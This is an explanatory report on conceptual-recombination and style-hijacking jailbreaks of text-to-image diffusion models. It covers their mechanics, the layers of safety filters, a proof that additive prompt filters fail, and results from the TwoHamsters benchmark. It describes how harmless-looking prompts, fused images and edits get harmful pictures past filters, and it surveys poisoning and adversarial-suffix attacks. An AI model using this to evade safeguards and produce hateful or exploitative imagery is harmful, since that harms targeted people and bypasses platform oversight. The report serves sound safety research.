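# Conceptual-recombination and style-hijacking attacks on text-to-image diffusion models

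## The two attacks and the checks they are meant to pass

A text-to-image model is an AI system that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. The best-known ones, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. Companies that offer these models to the public forbid some kinds of picture, usually sexual, violent or hateful ones, and enforce the ban with checks around the model. Security researchers use the word "jailbreak" for a request that gets past the checks and produces a forbidden picture.

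Conceptual recombination and style hijacking use requests that contain nothing that needs disguising, unlike many jailbreaks, in which the user misspells a banned word or replaces it with a code.

Conceptual recombination means asking for several individually harmless concepts in one image so that the scene as a whole is harmful. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, give the example of "child" and "arcade", which together can produce a picture of underage gambling. The example is a little contestable, because the two words fit a child playing pinball as well as a child feeding coins into what looks like a slot machine. Zhang and colleagues count an image as a case only if both concepts are visible and the combination is unsafe according to platform policies and human judgement.

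An attacker needs no special access for this. Zhang and colleagues, who call their test set TwoHamsters, describe three methods. The attacker can type a prompt, upload harmless pictures for the service to merge, or upload one harmless picture and ask for an edit that adds the other concept. They suggest deniability as a motive, because someone who spreads hateful memes or harasses a group this way can say that he never asked for anything objectionable.

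Style hijacking means naming an artist, genre or visual style in a prompt so that sensitive content the model learned to associate with it appears in the image. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) gives a mild example from a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. Some participants used text that has a known meaning in a particular culture but looks harmless to people who don't know that meaning, such as the name of an artist who made stylised homoerotic art.

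A style word can bring in content that the user never mentioned, even when the style is not a person's and nobody intends an attack. *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021) describes pilot experiments in which the researchers asked an early model for pictures in the style of popular social-media platforms. Some of the results resembled pornography or self-harm, though the prompts had requested neither. The paper suggests that the model had probably absorbed biases from the Internet, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

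In an image made by conceptual recombination, each object is harmless on its own, and the harm comes from how the objects relate. Style hijacking uses a harmless-looking prompt to produce an image that itself contains nudity or blood.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for Stable Diffusion, the model on which researchers have tried most attacks and defences. Newer models have different parts but broadly follow the same procedure.

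A network called the text encoder first turns the prompt into vectors that steer image generation. Stable Diffusion uses an encoder called CLIP, which accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words). CLIP learned from a vast number of captioned images, so its vector for a phrase reflects the pictures that people tend to pair with that phrase. The vector for an artist's name therefore reflects the artist's usual subjects as well as the brushwork.

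Generation then starts from pure noise. For speed, Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image rather than on its pixels. This compressed version is called the latent, written zₜ at step t. A denoising network estimates the noise in the current latent, the procedure removes some of it, and the network makes a new estimate from the result. After the last step, a decoder turns the latent into a full image.

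The network acquires this skill in training. Developers take a real image, add a known quantity of noise ε, and adjust the network ε_θ until its estimate comes close. The quantity they minimise is the average of

‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, c, t)‖²

where c stands for the encoded caption. The loss measures accuracy about noise and nothing else. It has no term for whether a picture is acceptable, so any safety has to come from the choice of training images, from later changes to the weights, or from checks outside the model.

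The words reach the picture through cross-attention, a calculation inside the denoising network. Each position in the latent produces a query vector, and each token of the prompt produces a key and a value. The network compares every query with every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and gives each position the corresponding mixture of values:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

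where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. A patch that is turning into a machine will tend to draw on the token "arcade", and a patch that is turning into a face on "child". A style name has no single object to settle on. Its influence can spread across the canvas, which is what the user wants when asking for watercolour and also what lets an unwanted association turn up anywhere in the scene.

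Last comes classifier-free guidance, a way of making the picture follow the prompt more closely. At every step the network makes two estimates, one with the prompt (c) and one with an empty prompt (∅), and the procedure combines them:

guided estimate = ε_θ(zₜ, ∅, t) + w · [ε_θ(zₜ, c, t) − ε_θ(zₜ, ∅, t)]

The prompt has no effect when the weight w is 0, and the formula returns the prompted estimate unchanged when w is 1. In practice w is larger than 1, which pushes the estimate further in the direction the prompt moves it. The bracket contains everything the prompt changes, and the formula cannot separate what the user spelled out from what the training images happened to associate with the words. If a style name pulls the estimate slightly towards nudity, guidance amplifies that pull too.

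The survey by Zhang and colleagues cites findings that Stable Diffusion struggles to put several objects into one picture and attaches properties to the wrong ones. These failures can block conceptual recombination. A model that leaves out the arcade produces a harmless picture of a child, but only because it failed to follow the prompt. Newer models are much better at drawing what the prompt lists, and in the TwoHamsters study Zhang and colleagues argue that this improvement makes them vulnerable to the attack.

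### Four layers of checks

Someone who downloads Stable Diffusion and runs it at home uses only the model. A commercial service places the model between filters and often behind a tool that rewrites or expands the prompt. TwoHamsters distinguishes the bare model from the full service, which matters when interpreting test results because a request that succeeds on the model may fail against the service built on it. TwoHamsters lists four kinds of protection that a service may have, though not every picture has to pass all four.

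The prompt filter checks the text of a request before the model generates an image, typically by matching patterns and looking for toxic vocabulary. It checks only the wording, and "child", "arcade" and artists' names are all unremarkable. *Copying style, Extracting value* (2024), a study of how illustrators regard AI imitation, cites a survey of text-to-image users in which artist names were the main addition to the subject of a prompt. An operator could block certain names, but blocking artist names in general would reject a large share of ordinary requests.

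The next layer is the model's own training, which does not inspect anything. Developers adjust the model's weights or internal features so that it draws unwanted content badly or not at all. One method, concept erasure, changes the weights so that the model no longer draws a chosen concept. This suits a target like nudity, but it is hard to see what one would erase to prevent underage gambling, since children and arcades both belong in plenty of legitimate pictures. *Erasing Concept Combination from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* addresses this gap and criticizes earlier work for dealing with specific high-risk concepts while neglecting combinations of benign ones. Developers also train models to follow instructions faithfully, and Zhang and colleagues, in the TwoHamsters study, expect that goal to take priority when it conflicts with caution about a subtle scene.

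The image filter checks the finished image for visible signs of explicit content, such as graphic violence or nudity, before it is shown. The two attacks should fare quite differently here. A picture of a child at a gaming machine has no such signs, but a competent filter should stop a picture that a style word has made gory, however innocent the prompt, provided the filter recognises gore in a painting as readily as in a photograph.

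A joint check examines the prompt and image together, so in principle it has all the information a human moderator would have. However, it may lack judgement. Zhang and colleagues point out that judging a combination requires social and cultural knowledge well beyond recognising objects. This objection is weaker than those against the other layers. A prompt filter runs before the image exists and so cannot examine it, whereas a joint check fails only if its model does not understand the scene, and such models are improving.

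*JailbreakDiffBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, groups prompt and image filters as "external safeguards" and distinguishes them from "internal" ones inside the model. These terms are common in the field, but they hide a practical difference. An operator can replace an external filter quickly but has to alter or retrain the model to change what it can generate.

### Other names and neighbouring attacks

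"Conceptual recombination" and "style hijacking" are descriptive labels, as the literature has no settled name for either attack. Zhang and colleagues call harmful combinations "Multi-Concept Compositional Unsafety". In *Hidden Dangers of Compositional Generation*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe the same danger, high-risk images that arise from combined concepts without any explicitly harmful content, and call their method the Composable Reassembly Attack. In *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, Liu, Lai and colleagues study a closely related attack, in which models generate pictures that contain writing. The picture and the writing are each safe alone but convey an unsafe message when read together.

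The word "hijacking" is easier to misread, because other researchers use it for a different kind of attack. *Mind the Trojan Horse* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2025) describes a "hijacking attack" on the image prompt adapter, an add-on that lets users steer a model with a reference picture. The attacker uploads pictures with alterations too slight to notice, and users who unknowingly submit them to an image service trigger the jailbreak. Style hijacking needs only a typed name, and the person typing it may know exactly what it will produce.

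*Customization under Fire* (2026) uses "concept hijacking" to mean poisoning. Hobbyists share small add-on files, known as LoRAs, that teach a model a new character or style, and an attacker can alter such a file so that it inserts propaganda or advertising into other people's pictures. Some of the add-ons in the experiments imitated particular fantasy artists, but this attack differs from style hijacking because someone has planted the association. One control result is still relevant to style hijacking, which depends on associations the model learned from its training images. With no add-on loaded, the base model produced Nike products in 13.8% of 500 images when the prompt mentioned sportswear. The model presumably learned that link from its training images, without anyone planting it.

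Poisoning can also produce explicit content. *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) describes a model poisoned so that an ordinary request for a photo of a cat returned nude women, while a request for a dog still returned dogs. The user who asks for the cat has not attacked the model, though the output might look like the result of a jailbreak, so the remedy is to secure the model's supply chain.

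Nonsense-word attacks alter the prompt and leave the model unchanged. In one method from Zhang and colleagues' survey, adding five random-looking characters to the end of a prompt is enough to change the picture substantially. A computer searches for characters that move the text encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the original prompt. This method only makes the picture stray from the prompt, but others use a similar search to get forbidden content past the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues consider it a weakness that such additions are conspicuous, since a defender can easily detect them. The TwoHamsters experiments exclude optimised or obfuscated prompts, so any harmful picture in those tests comes from ordinary wording.

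Style mimicry is harder to separate from style hijacking, because the two can begin with the same prompt. In mimicry, the attacker wants to copy an artist's style, and the artist is the one harmed. *StyleGuard* (2025) describes a crude method, which is to prompt a model with a well-known artist's name, and a more advanced one, which is to fine-tune (further train) the model on as few as 20 of the artist's works. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) counts mimicry as successful if a human observer would say that the new image has the artist's style, so even a harmless landscape can qualify. Style hijacking succeeds only if the image contains the sensitive material, and the quality of the imitation hardly matters.

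Adversarial images against language models are even less relevant here. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) altered an image to make chatbots that accept images more likely to produce a set of 66 derogatory sentences. Given that image, the chatbots also followed harmful instructions unrelated to those sentences. The attack uses an image to elicit harmful text, so the experiment has no bearing on what a text-to-image model will draw.

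## Theory: why judging concepts one by one misses a harmful combination

A list of forbidden content does little against conceptual recombination, because each concept in the request is acceptable on its own. TwoHamsters, by Zhang and colleagues, turns this observation into a formal definition.

Let V = {v₁, …, vₙ} be a set of visual concepts, and let G be the system that makes images, so that G(V) is the picture it produces when a user asks for all the concepts together. F is a safety judgement, equal to 1 for anything safe and 0 for anything unsafe. The concepts form a harmful combination if

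F(vᵢ) = 1 for every vᵢ in V, and F(G(V)) = 0.

In words, every concept is safe alone, but the image that the system makes of them together is not.

F represents an idealised judge who always agrees with platform policies and human opinion. No such judge exists, because policies differ between companies and people disagree about pictures. The definition therefore specifies what counts as a harmful combination but provides no way to find one. Harm under this definition also depends on the model, so a pair of concepts that a weak model cannot draw together does not count as a harmful combination for that model.

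For an image I, Zhang and colleagues write their test for a case as

F_unsafe(I) = 1 and F_align(I, v₁) · F_align(I, v₂) = 1.

F_unsafe is 1 when an image is unsafe, and F_align is 1 when a concept is visible in it. This leaves a small gap, because a picture of a child in an arcade with a bloody fight in the background would satisfy both conditions, though the fight has nothing to do with the pairing. Zhang and colleagues say their automatic evaluator also considers whether the harm comes from the combination, but the formula has no term for this.

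The definition covers any number of concepts, although the test set consists of pairs. An appendix gives some larger examples, such as a person of a particular race, an item of clothing and a dark street, which together make a racist stereotype. The definition is arguably too loose for larger sets. If two concepts already make a harmful picture, adding a harmless third usually gives a set that still meets the definition, even though the third concept adds nothing to the harm. A stricter version would also require every smaller subset to be safe.

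### Why adding up scores fails

The definition implies that a filter passes every such request if it judges concepts one at a time and judges them correctly. A less crude filter gives each concept a risk score, adds up the scores in a request, and blocks the request if the sum exceeds a threshold T. Such a filter can catch a single harmful pair. For example, if T is 10, "child" and "arcade" score 6 each, and every other concept scores 0, the filter blocks the two together but allows either one with anything else.

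Trouble starts when the filter has to deal with several pairs. The following example is this report's own. Take four concepts: a child (A), an arcade (B), a car (C) and a wine bottle (D). A and B together suggest underage gambling, and C and D suggest drink-driving. But a child and a car make a family outing, and an arcade and a wine bottle make a bar with gaming machines, so the filter should let those through. Writing s for the score, the designer needs

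s(A) + s(B) > T
s(C) + s(D) > T
s(A) + s(C) ≤ T
s(B) + s(D) ≤ T

Adding the first two lines gives a total of more than 2T for the four scores, but adding the last two gives at most 2T for the same scores, so no set of scores can satisfy all four lines.

In the earlier example, "child" and "arcade" have 6 points each, so "car" can have at most 4, or the filter blocks the family outing. "Wine bottle" then needs more than 6 points, or the filter misses the drink-driving. But "arcade" and "wine bottle" then total more than 12, and the filter blocks an ordinary bar. The designer can choose which mistake the filter makes, but cannot tune the scores to avoid every mistake. Converting the sum into a probability of harm, as many simple classifiers do, does not help, because a higher sum still means a higher probability.

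Concepts can be drawn as dots, with a line between every two that are harmful together. Mathematicians call the drawing a threshold graph if some set of scores and some threshold reproduce it. They have proved that the only obstacle is the pattern above, in which the members of two harmful pairs can swap partners to form two harmless pairs. The difficulty comes from concepts that belong to both harmful and harmless pairs, as nearly all everyday concepts do. Even a list that covers only gambling and drink-driving contains the pattern. A single concept that is dangerous alongside many others causes no difficulty, since the designer can give it a high score.

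Information theory offers another way to describe what the additive filter lacks. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) sets out a method that splits what two sources X and Y reveal about a target H into four parts:

I(H; X, Y) = Uni(H : X|Y) + Uni(H : Y|X) + Red(H : X, Y) + Syn(H : X, Y)

The first two parts are the information available only from X and only from Y, and Red is the information available from either one alone. Syn, the synergy, is the information available only from X and Y together. In the four-concept example, suppose X is either the child or the wine bottle, Y is either the arcade or the car, and all four pairings are equally likely. Two of the four are harmful. The chance of harm is still one half if we know only X or only Y, but knowing both tells us whether the pairing is harmful, so all of the information, one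 bit, is synergy.

Real requests are less extreme. The word "child" may well raise the odds of trouble a little, and a filter can use that if its operator accepts more false alarms. More importantly, the proof applies only to filters that add up a separate score for each concept. A classifier that reads the whole prompt can treat "child" differently when "arcade" appears nearby, and in the TwoHamsters tests one text classifier caught most of the harmful prompts. The argument therefore rules out only one design for prompt filters.

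### The number of combinations

Scoring every pair separately removes the contradiction, but someone has to assign the scores. With n concepts there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a vocabulary of 10,000 concepts has 49,995,000. It also has about 167 billion triples. A reviewer who judged one combination per second, nonstop, would need a little over a year and a half for the pairs and about 5,300 years for the triples.

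A computer can easily store fifty million entries, most pairs are plainly harmless, and an operator could have a language model do the first round of judging. Triples are a more serious obstacle, though most probably add nothing to the pairs they contain. Zhang and colleagues write that larger combinations make detection "exponentially harder", but they support this with illustrations and no measurements. The number of combinations of a fixed size grows as a power of the vocabulary size, and the growth becomes exponential only if the designer must consider combinations of every size.

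A complete table would also go out of date. Zhang and colleagues point out that a new meme or cultural association can make a previously safe combination harmful. Even a current table records only which concepts occur together. The pinball player and the young gambler share the entry "child, arcade", so a filter using the table would classify them the same way. To tell them apart, the filter also needs the relation between the concepts, which the formal definition leaves inside G instead of listing as a concept.

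### How a model puts concepts together

An image model needs no table of pairs to draw a pair. One clear mathematical account of how diffusion models can combine concepts comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*. Their method runs the denoising network once for each concept and adds the results. It starts from the probability of an image x given all the concepts c₁ to cₙ:

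p(x | c₁, …, cₙ) ∝ p(x) · ∏ᵢ [ p(x | cᵢ) / p(x) ]

The ratio for each concept measures how much more likely the image becomes when it has to show that concept, and the formula multiplies the ratios. This is valid if the concepts are independent once the image is fixed. A diffusion model's noise estimate corresponds, up to scale, to the slope of the logarithm of such a probability, and logarithms turn products into sums. At each step the method therefore uses

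combined estimate = ε_θ(zₜ, ∅, t) + Σᵢ wᵢ · [ε_θ(zₜ, cᵢ, t) − ε_θ(zₜ, ∅, t)]

where wᵢ sets the strength of concept i. With a single concept this is exactly classifier-free guidance.

One term in the sum moves the picture towards images with a child, another towards images with an arcade, and no term represents gambling. The result can still be a coherent scene because the network computes every estimate from the same half-finished latent, so each term changes in response to what the others have already added. The additive filter's scores, by contrast, stay the same whatever else is in the request.

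Liu and colleagues tested the method on synthetic scenes of simple solids. They trained the model on images labeled with the position of only one object, then used it to generate several objects at chosen positions. A classifier found every requested object in place in 86.42% of images with one position, 59.20% with two and 31.36% with three. The best rival method reached 7.34% with three. The method did much worse with relations such as "to the left of", and only 2.80% of images satisfied all three when it combined three relations. With ordinary text prompts, it sometimes attached a property to the wrong thing, producing a red bear when prompted for a bear in a red forest.

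The model in these tests combined conditions that appeared only one at a time in its training labels. If larger models do the same, a developer cannot prevent conceptual recombination just by removing harmful scenes from the training images, since the model can assemble those scenes from harmless parts. However, the tests used coloured blocks, so the result may not carry over to scenes such as underage gambling, and adding estimates does not always work. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) proves that linear addition gives a correct composition under certain conditions. It also describes a setting that violates them, in which attempts to combine many objects often produced no objects.

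Most users do not combine estimates in this way. They type one sentence, and the network makes one prompted estimate for all of it, which means that the concepts mix earlier. The text encoder lets each word's vector absorb information from the rest of the prompt. Newer models continue the mixing during generation. As Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, explain, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 put prompt tokens and image patches through a shared attention step:

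(o_x, o_p) = softmax(q_xp k_xpᵀ) v_xp

Here q_xp, k_xp and v_xp hold the combined queries, keys and values of the image patches (x) and the prompt tokens (p), and o_x and o_p are their respective outputs. Unlike ordinary cross-attention, where the image draws on fixed word vectors, the shared step updates the word vectors too. After a few layers, the vector for "arcade" can contain information about the child and the emerging picture.

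Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) show how much this mixing matters in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*. They trained small models from scratch to draw two coloured shapes in one of eight spatial relations, such as a red square above a blue circle. Some models received a fixed random vector for each word, which contained no information about neighbouring words. Others received vectors from T5, a pretrained language model that blends information across the sentence. Both kinds learned the task well but solved it differently.

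With random vectors, the researchers could follow the process step by step. One attention head (a unit that performs its own attention calculation) used the relation word to mark the part of the canvas where the first object should go. A later head used the shape word to draw the object in the marked area. Removing the first head's access to the relation words cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%.

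With T5, hiding the relation word from the image model made little difference. Hiding the second shape word cut accuracy on shapes and relations by 50%, because T5 had already encoded the relation in that word's vector. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by subtracting the part of the vector that corresponded to one relation and adding the part for another. The objects moved to the new arrangement and kept their shapes and colours. The encoding was also fragile, since inserting "the" before the second object reduced the largest T5 model's accuracy on relations from about 81% to 50%.

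### What attention maps and embeddings can reveal

If a model internally represented a scene as harmful, a defender could look for that representation instead of relying on a list of harmful combinations. Zhang and colleagues searched for one in FLUX.1, a recent model that follows prompts closely. They made attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture draws on each word of the prompt. The maps located the individual concepts but showed no separate signal for the harmful relation between them. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model combines the concepts without separately representing the unsafe meaning.

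That may be right, but the maps are weak evidence for it. An ordinary attention map exists only for words in the prompt, a limitation that Helbling and colleagues discuss. A prompt that names a child and an arcade yields a map for each but none for gambling, even if the network has represented gambling. The experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a stronger reason for doubt. They searched their T5 models for heads that linked the picture to the relation words and found no clear pattern, even though the models drew the relations correctly most of the time. The information about the relation was in the vector of an object word. FLUX.1 also takes its prompt vectors from T5, so the vector for "arcade" could contain a representation of the harmful relation while its map showed only an arcade. However, spatial relations are much simpler than social meanings, and nobody has shown that FLUX.1 stores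 social meanings in this way.

One better tool, from Helbling and colleagues, can map a concept that is absent from the prompt without changing the picture, so a researcher could map "gambling" in a FLUX.1 image. The researcher would need to compare the result with maps of innocent pictures of children in arcades, because the method divides each patch's weight among the concepts supplied and so always assigns some to "gambling". Another tool, *DiffusionPID* (2024), applies the decomposition into unique, redundant and synergistic information to pairs of terms in a prompt, so it measures a joint effect that a map for one word cannot show. It found high synergy where an attribute changed the look of an object. But a joint effect need not be harmful, so a defender could not tell from a high value which combinations to block.

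Zhang and colleagues also examined finished images with CLIP, which turns both images and texts into comparable vectors, called embeddings. They plotted the image embeddings with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional data in two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. Images of harmful combinations lay near or between the clusters of images showing the harmless concepts alone and did not form a clearly separate unsafe cluster.

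A t-SNE plot cannot establish whether such a cluster exists. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) presents datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show, even after the researchers changed its settings. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) also proves that a dataset with strongly separated clusters and one with almost no separation can give identical plots, because adding a constant to all the squared distances between points does not change the plot. A large constant makes the distances nearly equal, so the clusters almost disappear from the data but remain in the plot. Bergam and colleagues also destroyed the visible clusters in a plot by adding a single point to the data. The gaps and positions in the TwoHamsters plot are therefore weak evidence of the actual distances between the embeddings.

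Zhang and colleagues also compared the embeddings more directly using cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings without flattening them first. Images of harmful combinations stayed close to texts naming the harmless concepts, as expected, since a picture of a child in an arcade does contain a child and an arcade. But the images did not necessarily match texts naming the harm, which helps explain why a filter that compares images with descriptions of forbidden content might miss them. These similarities reflect how CLIP embeds the finished image, not what FLUX.1 computed while making it.

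Embeddings can still contain useful information when the match is weak. The automatic evaluator in the same study uses small classifiers trained on top of a frozen CLIP image encoder. Its safety ratings correlated with those of human experts at 0.83 on the study's own images and at 0.49 on combinations not in its training data. The drop suggests that the classifiers partly learned to recognise particular pairs, but a correlation of 0.49 would be hard to get if the embeddings contained no information about the harm.

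## Benchmark experiments on combinations of harmless concepts

Zhang and colleagues built TwoHamsters to measure how often conceptual recombination works on a model. It includes a list of harmful combinations, prompts that request them, and a way to judge thousands of pictures. The first version, from April 2026, covered about 17,500 prompts and ten models. A revision covered about 20,000 prompts and 13 models, and the TwoHamsters figures below come from that revision.

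### Building the test set

Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of harms from the safety rules of leading image services, then asked language models to propose pairs that fit their definition. Since the meaning of such a pair depends on region, culture and belief, they had the models answer as people from different backgrounds. A committee of experts screened the proposals and chose 51 pairs. These concern hate and discrimination (14 pairs), violence and self-harm (12), drugs, gambling and other restricted activities (9), disasters and public crises (8), sexual content (5), and harassment (3).

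Zhang and colleagues built the prompts from searches and text written by language models, using a blocklist to exclude explicit content. After removing about 20,000 near-duplicates, they had 80,000 prompts. They generated an image for each with FLUX.1 and used CLIP to compare it with the names of all the candidate concepts. They kept a prompt only if its image matched the intended concept better than any other, and they also dropped the weakest 5% of matches in each group. This step removed about 60,000 prompts.

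Three annotators, all study authors, checked the rest in two rounds. Each first viewed about 20,000 FLUX.1 pictures as thumbnails and discarded any that lacked the requested concepts or did not look as safe or unsafe as intended. The study then used LLaVA-Guard, a model that rates image safety, on each remaining picture of a harmful pair. The prompt included the picture's concepts, the harm it might do and the group it might target, and required an explanation of the violation before a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". The annotators rechecked pictures when the verdict was unclear or contradicted the label, and decided by majority vote.

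The annotators' agreement was 0.73 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, 0.73 means that two annotators disagree on between 13.5% and 27% of the items, depending on how unevenly the two answers occur. That is respectable for a question about social meaning, though it leaves many borderline pictures. The annotators had helped to design the study, so they knew which harm each picture was supposed to convey.

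The finished set has 5,851 prompts for harmful pairs and 11,702 for single concepts. Another 2,020 items cover safe combinations, image merging and image editing. These add up to 19,573, which is 500 fewer than the study's stated total of 20,073.

### Separating safety from poor drawing

When a prompt pairs two concepts that are harmful only in combination, the model may still produce a harmless image, either because it leaves out one of the concepts or because it draws both in a harmless scene. Only the second outcome is relevant to safety, so Zhang and colleagues report three rates.

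Suppose a model makes N images. A of them contain all the requested concepts, and H of those A images are also unsafe. Then

rendering rate R = A / N
defence rate D = 1 − H / N
conditional defence rate C = 1 − H / A

The rendering rate is the share of images in which all requested concepts appear. The defence rate is the share of requests that do not produce a harmful image containing all of those concepts. The conditional defence rate is calculated the same way, but only over images that contain every requested concept.

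Any two of the rates determine the third. H/N equals A/N times H/A, and H/A is 1 − C, so

D = 1 − R(1 − C)

For SD-v1.4, the oldest version of Stable Diffusion in the test, R is 48.59% and C is 14.67%, so the formula gives a defence rate of 1 − 0.4859 × 0.8533, or 58.54%. For FLUX.1, R is 99.35% and C is 0.93%, so the rate is 1 − 0.9935 × 0.9907, or 1.57%. Both results match the published rates.

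The same formula can also take the form

D = (1 − R) + R · C

1 − R is the share of images missing at least one concept, and R · C is the share that contain every concept and are still harmless. For SD-v1.4, missing concepts account for 51.41 of the 58.54 points, and harmless images with every concept present account for about 7. For FLUX.1, the corresponding figures are 0.65 and 0.92 points.

The study's automatic evaluator acts as the judge behind these numbers. It identifies the concepts in a picture with an accuracy above 98%.

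### Results for written prompts

Ten models received only text prompts and made one 512 × 512 pixel image per prompt, each using its default settings and a fixed random seed. This produced about 58,000 images of harmful pairs. The last column in the table comes from 500 prompts for harmless combinations.

| Model | Rendering rate | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate | Rendering rate, safe combinations |
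|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-v1.4 | 48.59% | 58.54% | 14.67% | 57.60% |
| SD-v1.5 | 47.97% | 58.71% | 13.93% | 60.30% |
| SD-v2.1 | 61.24% | 44.81% | 9.88% | 78.40% |
| SDXL | 76.78% | 28.45% | 6.81% | 89.80% |
| Playground v2.5 | 84.01% | 20.36% | 5.21% | 90.20% |
| PixArt-α | 82.54% | 21.47% | 4.87% | 92.80% |
| SD-v3.5 | 93.43% | 9.45% | 3.09% | 96.60% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.35% | 1.57% | 0.93% | 99.40% |
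| CogView4 | 94.43% | 7.82% | 2.39% | 98.20% |
| Janus-Pro | 74.00% | 30.83% | 6.52% | 17.80% |

The first three models date from 2022, and their scores are mainly of historical interest. They look safest because they often fail to draw the scene. If SD-v1.4 drew both concepts as reliably as FLUX.1 and its conditional defence rate stayed the same, its overall defence rate would drop from 58.54% to about 15%.

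The table is the main evidence for the claim by Zhang and colleagues that following prompts better makes a model more vulnerable. Part of this is arithmetic, because when the conditional defence rate is near zero, the defence rate is nearly 1 − R, so any improvement in drawing lowers it. The conditional defence rate is more informative. It would have to rise for better models to become safer, but it falls from about 14% in the oldest models to between 1% and 3% in those that draw most reliably.

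Nobody has tested why the older models do better on that rate. They may draw both concepts without the relation that makes the scene harmful, for example by showing a child who is merely in the same room as a slot machine. The judge may also be less accurate on their cruder pictures.

Janus-Pro drew 74.00% of the harmful pairs but, strangely, only 17.80% of the harmless combinations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training images rarely contained those combinations. That is possible, but the other nine models drew between 57.60% and 99.40% of them, and the study does not examine Janus-Pro's training data.

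### Merging and editing pictures

Zhang and colleagues also tested three models that accept pictures as well as text. They accessed GPT-image-2, OpenAI's commercial model, through its API and ran Qwen-Image and Step1x on their own machines. Each test had 510 cases, ten for each pair. The tests covered written prompts, merging two harmless pictures (fusion), and adding the second concept to a picture of the first (editing), in both directions.

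| Model | Method | Rendering rate | Defence rate | Conditional defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-image-2 | text | 87.75% | 15.95% | 4.22% |
| GPT-image-2 | fusion | 86.48% | 33.20% | 22.76% |
| GPT-image-2 | editing | 41.19% | 69.89% | 26.90% |
| Qwen-Image | text | 82.73% | 23.45% | 7.47% |
| Qwen-Image | fusion | 53.92% | 59.41% | 24.72% |
| Qwen-Image | editing | 41.41% | 70.99% | 29.94% |
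| Step1x | text | 85.71% | 18.76% | 5.22% |
| Step1x | editing | 47.61% | 65.92% | 28.42% |

With text alone, Zhang and colleagues find slightly better conditional defence in these models than in the earlier ten at similar rendering rates, but the difference is too small to mean much. Playground v2.5 renders 84.01% of the pairs and has a conditional defence rate of 5.21%, almost the same as Step1x's. GPT-image-2's rate of 4.22% is about 19 harmless pictures out of roughly 450, so a few more or fewer would change its rank.

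Editing has the highest defence rate, but most of GPT-image-2's 69.89% comes from the 58.81% of edits in which it left out at least one concept. The conditional defence rate is a fairer comparison, and it is still much higher with pictures than with text. For GPT-image-2, it rises from 4.22% with text to 22.76% with fusion, although the rendering rate hardly changes.

A commercial filter probably doesn't explain this rise, because Qwen-Image and Step1x ran locally and improved by similar amounts. A better guess is that a written prompt can describe how the two concepts relate, while two uploaded pictures leave the relation open, so the model may just put the child next to the machine. Even so, about three quarters of the merged or edited pictures that contained both concepts counted as harmful, and the merge instruction contained nothing a prompt filter would flag.

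### Differences between kinds of harm

Defence rates were lowest for harassment and hate speech, and higher for sexual content and regulated goods such as drugs. Zhang and colleagues say this is because sexual content and drugs often have visible signs that existing safety mechanisms already target, whereas a racist insinuation may have none.

The results for single pairs make this explanation doubtful. The average defence rate across the models was close to zero for flames with Notre-Dame but among the highest for flames with a school. Both pairs are in the disasters and public crises category, and fire is equally visible in both. A pair based on a stereotype about Asian people and mathematics was also among the best defended, although it is in the supposedly difficult hate speech category.

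The comparison uses the defence rate, so a pair scores well whenever models have difficulty generating it. That may explain the high defence rate of another pair, which needs an object suspended in a particular way. Conditional defence rates for each pair would help test this explanation, but Zhang and colleagues plotted only the defence rate. The category averages also rest on few examples, with three pairs for harassment and five for sexual content.

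### The effect of choosing prompts with FLUX.1

A prompt entered the test set only if a CLIP screen indicated that FLUX.1 had already drawn the intended concepts. Annotators then discarded prompts for harmful pairs if FLUX.1's pictures did not look unsafe. The CLIP screen raises FLUX.1's rendering rate, and the human check lowers its conditional defence rate. Because FLUX.1 had already produced harmful pictures from the remaining harmful-pair prompts, a defence rate near zero is roughly what one would expect.

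This selection does not fully explain the weakness. SD-v3.5 and CogView4 were not used to choose the prompts, yet both drew more than 93% of the harmful pairs, with conditional defence rates of about 3% and 2%. FLUX.1 also ranked first on the harmless combinations, which suggests that it does follow prompts very closely.

Prompt selection probably affects every model's results to some degree, because a prompt that works well on one good model will often work on another. Zhang and colleagues discarded three quarters of their prompts at the CLIP screen, but an ordinary user writing a prompt for one of these pairs would have no such screen. The published rates are therefore a poor estimate of how often a casual attempt would succeed. Running all the models on a random sample of the discarded prompts would show how much the screening changes the rates.

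### Which combinations count as harmful

Many of the 51 pairs, like "child" and "arcade", have an obvious innocent reading. Milk and banana make a milkshake. A meteor and the Earth could appear in a textbook, a sandstorm and a city in a weather report, and a car and a broken window in an insurance claim. A model that refused all such requests would be nearly useless for ordinary work, so the ideal defence rate on an unselected set of prompts for these pairs is well below 100%.

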